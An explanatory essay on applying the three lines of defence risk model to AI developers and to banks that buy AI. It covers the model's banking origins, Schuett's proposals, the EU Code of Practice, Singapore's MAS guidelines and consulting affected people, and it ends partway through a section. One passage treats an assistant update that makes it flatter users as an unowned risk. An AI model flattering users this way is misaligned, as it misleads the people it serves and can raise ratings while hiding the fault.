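# The three lines of defence model applied to AI: organisational roles, stakeholder feedback and evidence of effectiveness

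## The three lines model and its origin in banking

The three lines model divides the work of managing risk inside an organisation. The people whose work creates a risk must manage it, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. Older texts call the model the "three lines of defence". Banks were using it by the early 2000s, regulators recommended it more widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and it has since spread well beyond finance. The model assigns roles but does not specify how to measure a particular risk or how much of it to accept.

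A bank's trading floor illustrates the three lines. A trader buys and sells government bonds with the bank's money, and those bonds can lose value overnight. The trader is responsible for limiting losses as well as making a profit, and so hedges, stays within set limits and reports any breach. Traders and their managers are the *first line*. A risk officer in another department sets the limit, say a maximum loss of £2 million in a day, compares the desk's positions with it every evening and asks for an explanation when the numbers look odd. The officer also helps the traders, for instance by working out how much a new kind of bond could lose in a crisis. Risk officers and compliance staff are the *second line*, which supports, monitors and challenges the traders but is not responsible for their products. Some months later, an internal auditor examines the records for a sample of trading days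 to check whether the trader reported every breach, whether the risk officer acted on the reports and whether the limit was sensible. Internal auditors are the *third line*.

The auditor reports to the *board*, which oversees management on behalf of the owners and others with a stake in the bank. The auditor gives the board *assurance*, which is a statement, backed by evidence and made by someone independent of the work, on whether the controls on a risk are adequate. *Integrated risk assurance*, from the Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, similarly defines assurance as an objective examination of evidence that leads to an independent assessment. The risk officer's evening report is also useful to the board, but it provides weaker assurance on the limits because the same officer set them.

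In practice, banks draw the boundaries in much the same places. The Nordic bank NOBA writes in *1st Line of Defence* that its business units and support functions make up the first line. The second line consists of two departments, Risk Control and Compliance, both independent of the first.

### Who reports to whom

The trader and the risk officer work in separate departments, because the officer's challenge would be worth little otherwise, but both ultimately report to the chief executive. The first two lines are both part of management by design, since the chief executive has to manage the bank's risks as well as its business and needs specialists to do so. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, published a version of the model in 2020. In it, the board delegates resources and authority to management, and responsibility for managing risk comes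 with that authority. A diagram in IIA-Australia's *CAE Roadblocks* (2026) accordingly shows lines 1 and 2 inside the line management structure and line 3 outside it.

The auditors are placed outside management because directors need a source of information that executives do not control. Most directors do not work at the bank. They have limited sight of its daily running, as the Chartered IIA points out, and they rely on assurances from others. Much of what they read about the bank's risks comes from executives, whose pay and reputation may depend on how good those reports look. A chief executive who wants to keep a run of limit breaches from the board can pressure the trader and the risk officer, since both work for the chief executive. It is harder to pressure an auditor who answers to the board, so directors can compare what management tells them with what the auditors found.

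That independence has limits, because internal auditors are still employees. The usual compromise is that the audit department reports to the board, usually to its audit committee, on the substance of its work, and to a senior executive on administration. *Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026) describes a survey from late 2025 of 373 heads of internal audit, most of them at US organisations. Most had this direct line to the board, but the administrative arrangements varied a good deal.

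How much independence an audit function needs is disputed. In a draft of its newest text on the model, circulated in March 2026, the IIA listed "essential elements" of independence, including the reporting relationship, authority over the scope and planning of audits, unrestricted access to information and protection from retaliation. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026), an association of company secretaries and general counsel, objected that organisations can achieve independence in different ways, and that a missing element should not by itself count against an audit function. The objection is partly right, but an audit head who lacks any of these four elements is independent only as long as management allows it, so all four are useful to ask about when assessing a third line.

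### How the model spread

The origins of the three lines model are unclear, and Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, reports theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. It probably took shape within a few years of 2000. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards, suggested a similar approach to risk oversight in 1999. Schuett says the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. The regulator's report noted that many firms had already adopted a "three lines of defence" approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from Protecht, which makes risk management software.

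The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management had helped cause. Regulators began paying more attention to chief risk officers and boards' risk committees and, as Schuett recounts, started to recommend the three lines. Many risk professionals first heard of the model in those years. This is odd given the 2003 report, since a good number of firms already had the recommended arrangement, at least on paper.

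Some countries made the recommendation a rule, with differing requirements. The Central Bank of the UAE (2019) requires banks to build the three lines into their management of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems. The stricter rule in the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Senior Management* (2014) says firms must be able to demonstrate that the approach "is operating satisfactorily" and explain how the board and senior management make sure of it. A bank can meet the UAE wording largely with an organisation chart, but would need records of actual challenges and their outcomes to meet Bahrain's.

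Professional bodies spread the model beyond banking. According to Protecht, the European federations of risk managers and of internal auditors included it in joint guidance on an EU company law directive in 2010, with a diagram that the IIA adapted for its own paper in January 2013. The IIA's international reach made its version dominant. In July 2015 COSO, the US body behind a widely used internal control framework, published a white paper on the three lines. According to FM magazine's *Using three lines of defence to manage internal controls*, the white paper was needed because the COSO framework did little to establish who was responsible for the duties it described.

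Surveys suggest that the model is now very widely used. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model as the IIA set it out. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented it, and the share was 96% among financial institutions. Schuett cites both surveys. The most recent figure comes from the Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, based on responses from 3,235 audit and risk professionals between September and November 2025. Of these, 72% worked in organisations that use the model to define roles between the second and third lines.

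The 2015 figure excludes respondents who did not know the model, which pushes it up. The three surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so the difference between the 75% and 72% figures is not evidence of decline. The respondents to each survey came wholly or largely from internal audit, a profession to which the model gives a prominent role, and they were describing their own employers.

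Organisations that report using the model can still blur the second and third lines. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents said their head of internal audit also oversaw or held some second-line duties, most often the company-wide risk management programme. In the bank example, the auditor would then be checking limits that their own boss had helped to set. The Internal Audit Foundation sees the overlap as both an opportunity and a risk to independence. Over the previous five years, 39% of respondents had seen the two functions move closer together.

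### The IIA's versions of 2013, 2020 and 2026

The IIA's versions of the model are the best known. Its 2013 paper, *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control*, defines the first line as management control, the second as the risk and compliance functions that management sets up, and the third as independent assurance. Examples of second-line functions include financial control, security, risk management, quality, inspection and compliance. The paper places the board and senior management outside the lines, as the parties the lines serve.

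Regulators and companies adopted the 2013 version as a governance framework, but that may not have been its purpose. Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, recalls asking IIA leaders at the time what it was for. They said it was meant to explain internal audit and how auditors relate to management and to other people who check or oversee, not to be a governance framework for organisations to adopt.

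In July 2020 the IIA dropped "defence" from the model's name, explaining that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves (IIA, 2020). Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* reports that one of the six principles behind the new version concerned creating and protecting value. The IIA now treated the first two lines as roles within management, rather than placing senior management above them. It also expected the second line to provide expertise and support as well as to monitor and challenge. The version sometimes dated 2024 is the 2020 paper, whose wording the IIA adjusted that September to match the glossary of its new auditing standards.

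The current version, *Assurance and Advice in Support of Effective Governance: Three Lines Model*, dates from 8 July 2026 and has a new formal status as a Statement of Position. The IIA's *IPPF Updates* (2026) reports that the IIA gave this name to its position papers and moved them from its advocacy arm to the arm that handles standards and guidance. The model itself has barely changed. Protecht finds no material difference from the 2020 version, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, also describes the core structure as intact. Management "owns and manages risks" and designs and operates the controls. Second-line roles provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Internal audit gives independent assurance and may also give advice, provided it takes on no management responsibility.

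The changes are in audience and emphasis. The board is now the main intended reader, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). The IIA separates assurance, which evaluates whether controls are adequate and effective, from advice, which points out emerging issues and possible improvements. It gives more attention to coordination, outsourcing and when one line can rely on another's work. It also restates that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards, which matters because many already have such duties.

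The most ambitious form of coordination is "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk and compliance staff plan and report together so that the board gets a single picture of the risks. The IIA recommends it, but the Statement describes it as "not a structural requirement" in a passage reprinted in the IIA's newsletter *Tone at the Top* (2026). The same newsletter cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer, in which only 9% reported a mature effort and 60% had not started or were at an early stage.

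Marks makes two criticisms of the new text that matter to anyone drawing an organisation chart from it: the examples of second-line functions have gone, and the definition now fits a great many teams. Information security, for example, designs and operates controls, which is first-line work, but also advises and challenges, which is second-line work. Finance also does both. Marks welcomes the wording as a move away from the idea that risk staff "oversee" the business, but that change predates 2026. Schuett's summary of the 2020 version already described the second line as assisting, monitoring and challenging. The criticism about breadth still holds, however. The Statement does not specify which line a given team belongs to, so an organisation has to decide for itself and record the decision.

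Protecht also questions the IIA's choice of internal audit to integrate assurance. In its commentator's experience, the second line is better suited to the task because risk staff work more closely with the business. An uncharitable reading of the 2026 papers is that they extend auditors' reach into the work of risk departments. That suspicion is reasonable because the IIA is the auditors' own association, but much depends on how seriously boards take the safeguards.

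### The difference from defence in depth

The older name can lead readers to confuse the model with *defence in depth*, a principle from military planning that engineers apply to nuclear plants and computer networks. It means stacking safeguards so that when one fails, the next still stops the harm. For an AI system, the safeguards might be training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type, filtering what the model produces, and monitoring accounts for misuse. If three filters each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) gets past all three.

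That calculation does not apply to the three lines, which are groups of people with different duties. Internal auditors review the first two lines' work weeks or months after it is done, and do not screen dangerous requests before they reach the model. The lines are also not statistically independent, because the second line often knows only what the first line shows it.

The two ideas fit together. Building and running the filters is first-line work. A second-line reviewer might ask whether the filters fail independently or one trick defeats all three. An auditor would check that someone asked that question and acted on the answer. A company can therefore have many technical safeguards without having the three lines, or have all three lines but only a single weak filter for them to oversee.

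### How the model reached AI

Early suggestions to use the model for AI were brief. Schuett lists a short passage by Nunn (2020) on discrimination risks, a section of a 2021 blog post by the consultancy PwC, and an AI auditing framework that the IIA published in three parts in 2017 and 2018. The three lines did not play a key role in the IIA framework. The most official mention came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in a playbook that accompanied the second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2022. NIST suggested that organisations implement the three lines or a related mechanism, but did not specify how.

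Jonas Schuett, then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and now publishing as Jonas Freund, tried to fill that gap with the paper of December 2022. He examined how companies that build state-of-the-art AI systems, from research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind to Google and Microsoft, could implement the model, and how far doing so would reduce the risks from AI. The second question was open because there was no good evidence that the model works, even for banks.

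Schuett also changed the model's purpose. A bank's trading limits mainly protect the bank, whereas Schuett mainly wanted to prevent harm to individuals, groups and society, and only secondarily to reduce a company's own exposure to lawsuits or bad publicity. These aims sometimes coincide, since preventing an accident also prevents the lawsuit, but a structure built to protect a company will not automatically detect harm that does not affect the company.

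There was little existing practice to draw on. In 2022 Schuett found no mention of the model in the big technology companies' filings with the US securities regulator or in their other publications, and no public evidence that the smaller research labs used it. The big companies seemed to have internal audit departments, but neither they nor the labs had published an account of which of their researchers, managers and reviewers belonged to which line.

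## Assigning the three lines in an AI company

To set up the three lines, an AI company first lists its risks. For each risk, it then names one owner, someone to challenge that owner and someone to check both. The company starts with the risks rather than the organisation chart because the chart shows only existing teams, so a risk that no team handles would be left out.

Fernhill is a hypothetical developer with 600 staff and one product, a general-purpose assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day. About 350 staff work in research and engineering, including 40 on technical safety. Fernhill also has eight lawyers and compliance officers, but no risk officers or internal auditors.

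### Naming the risks

Each risk on Fernhill's list has to be specific enough that someone can test for it and a named person can be held responsible for managing it. "Misuse" is too vague to meet this standard, but "the assistant gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent" does meet it. Schuett makes the first line responsible for finding risks, and suggests using published taxonomies, databases of past incidents and wargames to find them.

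At Fernhill's scale of 10 million conversations a day, even rare failures happen daily. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is with a user in acute distress, and the assistant handles 1% of those badly. That makes 10,000 such conversations a day, 100 of them handled badly. A team that reads 500 randomly chosen conversations a day would find a bad one about once every 200 days (500 × 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.005 a day). Whoever owns this risk therefore needs a way to identify distressed users, and whoever challenges the owner should ask how many of those users that method misses.

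### Owners, challengers and auditors

The manager whose work creates a risk owns it. In Schuett's mapping, the lowest-level risk owner at a large technology company is the manager in charge of an AI product. Where AI is only one component of the product, the owner is whoever leads the work on that component, such as the research lead for WaveNet, the speech generator inside Google Assistant. At a research laboratory, the owner is the senior researcher who runs the project. Managers of wider areas, such as gaming or reinforcement learning, are the next level up, and an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer is at the top.

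Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for a risk between executives, because each then carries less of it. This is awkward for a company with separate heads of research and product, but it can still divide the list of risks between them, provided only one of them is ultimately responsible for each risk.

Owners estimate and reduce their risks, for example by further training a model on carefully chosen data or by restricting who can use it. They also see to legal compliance and report to the board on how well these measures are working. They need the authority to change the product, or at least to hold it back until someone more senior decides.

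The second line works under a chief risk officer, who is solely accountable for the risk management process and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Risk, legal and compliance staff draft policies and templates, train researchers and advise on questions the first line cannot answer alone. They also monitor how well the first line manages risk. Schuett suggests indicators such as the number of risks identified, the number of incidents and the share of staff trained. These are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If Fernhill records no incidents in a month, its assistant could have treated distressed users well, or staff could have missed the 3,000 conversations in which it did not.

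Lawyers are in the second line if they write opinions and cannot make decisions, but Schuett counts them as first line if they are responsible for making sure the company complies. If the same team does both, the company should record which lawyer does what.

In 2022 most large technology companies already had risk teams, but these dealt mainly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation. Schuett recommends widening their duties to cover harm to society. A separate AI risk team seems less desirable to Schuett because it could blur who is responsible. Laboratories usually had no risk team and would have to create one or give the work to people in other teams. Fernhill, which has no risk team, hires a chief risk officer.

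The head of internal audit checks the first two lines. Schuett advises large technology companies to "bring AI to internal audit" and laboratories to "bring internal audit to AI". A large company already has auditors who report to the board, but they often neglect AI's effects on society, so it should set up a group within the existing department or assign a few of its auditors to AI. A laboratory has plenty of people who understand AI but usually nobody whose job is to audit them, so it must create a team or appoint at least one person. Researchers who review a colleague's model are not internal auditors, because they still work for management.

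Schuett says an ethics board can also do third-line work, usually alongside internal audit, if it belongs to the organisation but is independent of management. This may suit a laboratory that already has such a board, but the members would need time and access to records, which part-time outside advisers often lack.

### The EU Code of Practice

A similar division of roles appears in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the Code and use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The official text is on the European Commission's website, and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces all three chapters (Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security) on an unofficial site. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and its Measure 8.1 deals with who is responsible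 for what.

| Responsibility in Measure 8.1 | Equivalent | Who holds it | Lighter terms for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board | A board committee, such as risk or audit, or another suitable independent body | One board member may hold it |
| Ownership | First line | Executives who run research or product, and the managers under them | None |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product | At least one executive has the task |
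| Assurance | Third line | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit function and outside review as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the arrangements itself |

The executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that may produce the risk. For example, a head of research who has promised a model by March should not also decide whether the March safety tests were good enough. Someone else has to be able to object without missing a target of their own.

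This separation is not an absolute requirement. A signatory automatically counts as fulfilling Measure 8.1 if it follows all the terms in the table's third column, or the lighter terms if it is small. Another arrangement may also be acceptable, but the signatory would have to justify it. The wording for small firms does not repeat the ban on combining the roles, so the head of research at a 40-person start-up could apparently do both jobs. The board's periodic assessment may then be the only independent review of the risks.

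The lighter terms apply to small and medium-sized enterprises and to "small mid-caps". The Commission's 2025 definition limits small mid-caps to fewer than 750 staff and also sets financial limits, so Fernhill might qualify if its revenue were modest. Using the concession would be unwise, because headcount is a poor guide to how much harm an AI company can do. Fernhill's 600 staff run a product that handles 10 million conversations a day.

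Schuett's mapping leaves identifying and estimating risks to the first line, whereas Measure 8.1 of the Code includes "conducting risk assessments" among the second-line executive's duties. The owner is still responsible for managing the assessment process. One workable reading is that second-line staff run the important tests, or at least rerun them, and the owner has to act on the results.

Such tests use a lot of computing power. Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities should therefore get computational resources, along with staff, money and access to information. Without its own allocation, the second line would have to ask the research department for computer time to check that department's results.

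Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the Act's own obligations are binding. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version.

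Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 8.1, and Meta declined to sign. Signing commits a company to allocating the four responsibilities, but does not show whether the named second-line executive has ever changed a decision.

### Where technical safety teams belong

Technical safety teams are hard to assign to one line because they do two kinds of work. Fernhill's 40 safety staff train the model to refuse dangerous requests and build the filters around it. They also test whether the model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and write the report on whether the safeguards are good enough. Marks noticed the same mix of work in information security.

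Schuett observes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and says companies should "arguably" avoid giving them second-line duties. Schuett offers little argument for this, but one possible reason is that people who have spent six months working on a filter want it to pass. Safety staff in the first line can also sit with the researchers and influence training choices early, and much of a model's behaviour depends on those choices. The drawback is that their manager then answers to the same executive who wants the model finished.

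The argument for placing the safety team in the second line is its expertise. Schuett reports the standing criticism that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the first line. That weakness could be serious in AI. A compliance officer can confirm that a test for dangerous abilities took place, but may not be able to tell whether the testers tried hard enough to bring those abilities out. The safety team can tell, but if the whole team moves to the second line, it ends up reviewing filters it built itself. Research leads, who are supposed to own the risks, may also start to regard safety as another department's job.

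The remaining option is to split the team. Fernhill could leave 30 people in research to build safeguards and move ten evaluators to the chief risk officer. This also has a technical advantage, because a test becomes less informative once the builders have trained the model against it, and a separate group can withhold some of its tests from the builders. But both groups would lose colleagues they consult, and evaluators who no longer build anything may fall behind on how the newest models work. The evaluators would also depend on the research department for access to unreleased versions.

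For a company of Fernhill's size, the benefits of the split outweigh those drawbacks. The split also provides a rule for individual cases, which is that nobody should be assigned to judge a safeguard that they built or that counts towards their bonus. A company with four safety specialists has too few to divide into departments, but it can still apply the rule by having them test each other's projects or by paying an outside evaluator.

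### Finding the gaps

With owners, challengers and an auditor in place, Fernhill can check whether they cover the list. The chief risk officer asks each team lead separately which risks are theirs and who is responsible for the rest. The answers for six of the risks look like this:

| Risk | Owner (first line) | Challenge (second line) | Check (third line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making weapons | Research lead for model training | Evaluators under the chief risk officer | Auditor traces failed tests to see whether fixes followed |
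| Bad replies to users in acute distress | Product lead for the assistant | Risk officer, advised by a clinician | Auditor examines how the risk officer estimated missed cases |
| Leak of stored conversations | Head of infrastructure | Privacy lawyer | Auditor samples the access records |
| Theft of the trained model | Head of infrastructure | Security specialist under the chief risk officer | Auditor compares access rights with current jobs |
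| An update makes the assistant flatter users | Research lead names the product lead; product lead names the research lead | Risk officer reads both teams' reports, and neither covers it | Not in the audit plan |
| False claims about people who do not use the assistant | Nobody | Lawyers answer letters of complaint | Not in the audit plan |

Nobody at Fernhill is responsible for the risk that its assistant makes false claims about people who don't use it. The product team learns about problems from users, but a man whom the assistant wrongly describes as a convicted fraudster may not be a user, and he may never find out why a landlord turned him down. Fernhill's lawyers reply when someone writes in, but they cannot change the product. Even one such claim in every million conversations would mean ten a day. Schuett suggests that companies may have a blind spot for diffuse risks like this,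 where the harm is spread thinly over many people.

Flattery differs because two teams know about the risk and each believes the other is handling it. The researchers run a standard set of tests before handing over a new version, and assume that the product team monitors the assistant's tone in live use. The product team watches for crashes and falling user ratings, and assumes that the researchers have already checked the tone. Ratings will not reveal the problem either, since people who enjoy flattery may rate the assistant more highly. If the chief risk officer had filled in the table alone, from job descriptions, they would probably have listed one of the two leads as the owner and the gap would have stayed hidden.

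Fernhill's chief technology officer, who runs both research and product, assigns flattery to the product lead, who controls the rollout of updates and can withdraw one quickly. The research lead has to supply a test for it. The chief technology officer assigns false claims to the manager of the assistant's factual answers, one level down, because the product lead would otherwise own three of the six risks. Schuett lists lack of time among the causes of gaps, along with lack of expertise or information. The chief risk officer names a challenger for each of the two risks, and the auditor adds both risks to the audit plan.

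Overlapping responsibilities are less of a problem than gaps. For catastrophic risks, Schuett would accept some wasted effort to avoid leaving anything uncovered, so two groups can both test whether a model gives weapons instructions, as long as one person is responsible for the result.

We don't know how often gaps like these cause harm. Schuett thinks it plausible that they contributed to some of the cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but found no public data that would confirm or rule this out. The exercise is still worth doing, because it takes the chief risk officer perhaps a week, and at Fernhill it showed that two of six risks were unmanaged.

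### When a bank buys the model

Most organisations that use AI did not build it, and they need owners too. Suppose a bank in Singapore buys Fernhill's model to summarise small businesses' loan applications. Loan officers read only the summary when they are busy. If the model leaves out a large confirmed order, the bank may turn down a sound borrower.

The bank's head of small-business lending owns that risk, rather than the IT department that installed the model or the purchasing department that signed the contract, because lending creates the risk. Risk and compliance staff challenge the head of lending, and the bank's internal auditors check the work of both. Fernhill is not one of the bank's lines. Fernhill's auditor may have examined how the company tests for weapons instructions, but that does not help the bank judge a loan summary.

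The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, takes a similar view of who is accountable. It consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026, covering all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS expects boards and senior management to oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities" and to set the institution's appetite for risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Institutions are also accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*), so the bank cannot pass responsibility for its loan decisions to Fernhill.

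The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. The requirements on AI life cycle controls, and on staff and technical capability, follow a year later. Banks therefore have to settle who is accountable before most of the detailed controls fall due, which is sensible. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, need further guidance.

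According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, MAS's November 2025 draft proposed that each institution keep an inventory of its AI and assign clear roles for identifying where staff use it. The institution would then rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the business relies on it, both before and after controls. The loan summaries would score high on reliance if officers had stopped opening the full applications. The head of lending is well placed to know whether they have, but may be reluctant to report it. The draft also included an independent review before deployment, which the bank's second line would carry out.

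Where the risks are material, MAS might also expect a dedicated oversight group drawn from several departments, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. Such a group can help coordinate the work, but the bank should still record one person as the owner of each risk. Otherwise, everyone in the group may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the bank did not knowingly buy any AI. For example, the credit agency that sends the bank reports on borrowers might start using Fernhill's model to write them, and the bank cannot test a model it does not know about. MAS still appears to hold the institution accountable. The bank's best protection is a contract that requires suppliers to disclose their use of AI, and a named person who reads the disclosures.

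Updates can open the same gap between two companies that Fernhill found between two of its teams. Fernhill tests each new version for general use and assumes that customers test it for their own uses, while the bank assumes that each new version is at least as good as the old one. The head of lending can close this gap by requiring notice of updates and running each new version on, say, 300 past loan applications before the bank switches to it. If none of the 300 summaries has a serious omission, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (3 ÷ 300). With 20,000 applications a year, that could still mean up to 200 bad summaries, so loan officers should keep reading some applications in full.

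## Getting input from affected people before release

The bank's test on 300 past applications can show whether a summary omits facts that loan officers look for, but not whether those are the right facts. Suppose a florist earns most of her year's income in February and May and applies for a loan in October. The head of lending, the risk officer and the internal auditor might all approve a summary that accurately gives her sales for the past three months. The florist would see at once that it leaves out her busiest months and makes her healthy business look like it is failing.

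People in all three lines work for the same organisation, read the same documents, often have similar backgrounds and seldom live with the results of the system's mistakes. An internal auditor's independence protects against pressure from executives, but an independent auditor may still not know how a florist's business changes over the year. Affected people can supply this knowledge before release, while the organisation can still change the design cheaply. Complaints and appeals bring it in only after the system has harmed someone.

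### What NIST asks for

NIST's playbook mentions the three lines only briefly, but NIST is more specific about outside views. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Under GOVERN 3.1, a team of staff with varied demographics, disciplines, experience and backgrounds should inform decisions about AI risk. GOVERN 5.1 says the organisation should also have policies to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system about how it could affect individuals and society.

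Under GOVERN 5.2, the team should regularly build "adjudicated" feedback into the system, which implies that someone has already decided which points to accept. MAP 5.2 calls for staff and documented practices for maintaining regular contact and using what people report. NIST places this work early, and says an organisation that has mapped a system's effects should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy it.

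The wording is easy to satisfy without consulting outsiders. People "external to the team" can still work for the organisation, so Fernhill could meet GOVERN 5.1 by asking its own sales department. MEASURE 1.3 mentions users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides whether to consult them. A company that wants outside views should require in its policy that some feedback come from people who do not work there.

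NIST is now revising the framework. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. GOVERN 3.1 is an obvious candidate for change because it sits under a heading about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The three feedback provisions use none of those terms. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI (for "super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, which keeps the four functions of govern, map, measure and manage. The 2023 provisions remain the ones to cite until NIST finalises the text, though a company that copies their numbers into its policies should expect to update them.

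### How to run a consultation

Fernhill plans a feature that searches the web for a named person and summarises the results. The manager of factual answers, who already owns the risk of false claims about non-users, also owns the risk from this feature.

The manager begins by listing the people the feature could harm, most simply by tracing who is affected by an answer. A landlord who looks up a prospective tenant by name may reject them after reading the summary, and the tenant's children then lose the flat too. The list also includes people who share a name with a criminal, people with old convictions that employers may no longer hold against them, and people hiding from a violent partner. These people may not be Fernhill users, so a pop-up survey inside the assistant would miss most of them. Fernhill would do better to approach tenants' advisers and domestic violence charities, and to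 pay them for their time.

The next step is to choose a method. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Deciding together on AI in the city with a new handbook* describes a handbook that offers fifty. Interviews are a sensible start for a company doing this for the first time. If one affected person in ten would raise a given problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen interviewees will raise it (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one in 100 would raise it, the chance falls to 18%, so Fernhill should seek out people at particular risk instead of relying on a random sample.

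The questions need as much care as the sample. "Do you trust AI?" is useless because no decision at Fernhill depends on the answer. "Should the assistant refuse to look up people who are not public figures?" is better. Fernhill can check each question by writing beside it what it would change after each possible answer, and delete the question if nothing would change. Fernhill should also tell participants in advance which decisions are still open. After a workshop with Amsterdam residents, IEAI (2025), a German institute for AI ethics, concluded that organisers need clear objectives to keep participants' expectations in line with the likely results.

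Fernhill then records every objection, with an owner and a reply:

| Objection | Owner | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Four men in my town have my name, and one is in prison | Manager of factual answers | Accepted: the assistant asks for a second identifying detail and declines if it still cannot tell people apart |
| My former partner only needs to know where I work | Product lead | Accepted: the assistant withholds the addresses and workplaces of private individuals |
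| Nobody should be able to look me up at all | Chief technology officer | Not accepted: people can opt out, and the board's risk committee receives the objection with the reasons |

The last reply is weak because people can only opt out of a feature they have heard of. But the board can see this weakness in the record, whereas a summary saying that participants "raised some privacy concerns" would hide it.

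Turning conversations into entries like these is difficult. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people whose job is to bring users and affected people into machine learning projects. They found that messy information about people's circumstances is inherently hard to fit into a technical system. For example, an engineer might turn the second objection into "remove home addresses" and leave the workplace in. It helps to keep the participant's own words next to the engineer's version and ask the participant whether the two match.

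The risk owner, in the first line, replies to objections and makes the changes. Second-line staff should choose the participants and keep the record, because an owner with a launch date has a reason to invite friendly people and leave awkward remarks out of the record. Months later, an internal auditor, in the third line, can pick ten accepted objections and check whether each one led to a change in the product.

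### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Timing | Secrecy | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Low: mainly staff time and fees | Weeks, before design starts | Good: the interviewer can describe a situation without naming the product | Depends heavily on who writes the summary |
| Advisory panel | Moderate and recurring: fees, training, support | Throughout development | Workable with confidentiality agreements | High if management must reply in writing, otherwise low |
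| Public consultation | Moderate to high: someone has to read the responses | Months, early on | None | Public pressure to respond, though organised groups may dominate |
| Testing by outside experts | High per person | Once a working version exists | Workable with confidentiality agreements | High for specific faults that engineers can reproduce |
| Testing by lay people | Low per judgement | Once a working version exists | Limited: many people see the outputs | Good for tone and offence, poor for whether the product should exist |

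Companies that don't consult anyone before a launch usually give secrecy as the reason. Secrecy rules out a public consultation on an unannounced product, but a company can still interview people about what happens when a landlord looks someone up online and finds the wrong person. Confidentiality agreements are reasonable for technical details, but they become a problem if they stop panel members from saying after the launch that the panel objected.

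Organisations can also combine methods, as the city of Amsterdam did when it developed a vehicle with AI-powered cameras to scan its streets. It first surveyed 862 people online to find the main concerns. About 40 of them then discussed trade-offs in a focus group, and a panel of 15, including both critics and supporters of AI, worked on the design. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025), a case study from a European non-profit, puts the budget for participation at €30,000. The process added months to the normal schedule, and some people involved felt it slowed development without improving the result. For an AI company, the delay would probably be a bigger obstacle than the money.

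Fernhill could get much of the benefit from 20 interviews before design starts and one round of testing a near-final version with laypeople. Interviews that early can still change what the feature is for, and the testing catches faults nobody could have described in advance.

### Whether different reviewers find different faults

The case for varied reviewers assumes that people from different backgrounds judge the same output differently. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?* using 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The 637 raters in the main analysis came from 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

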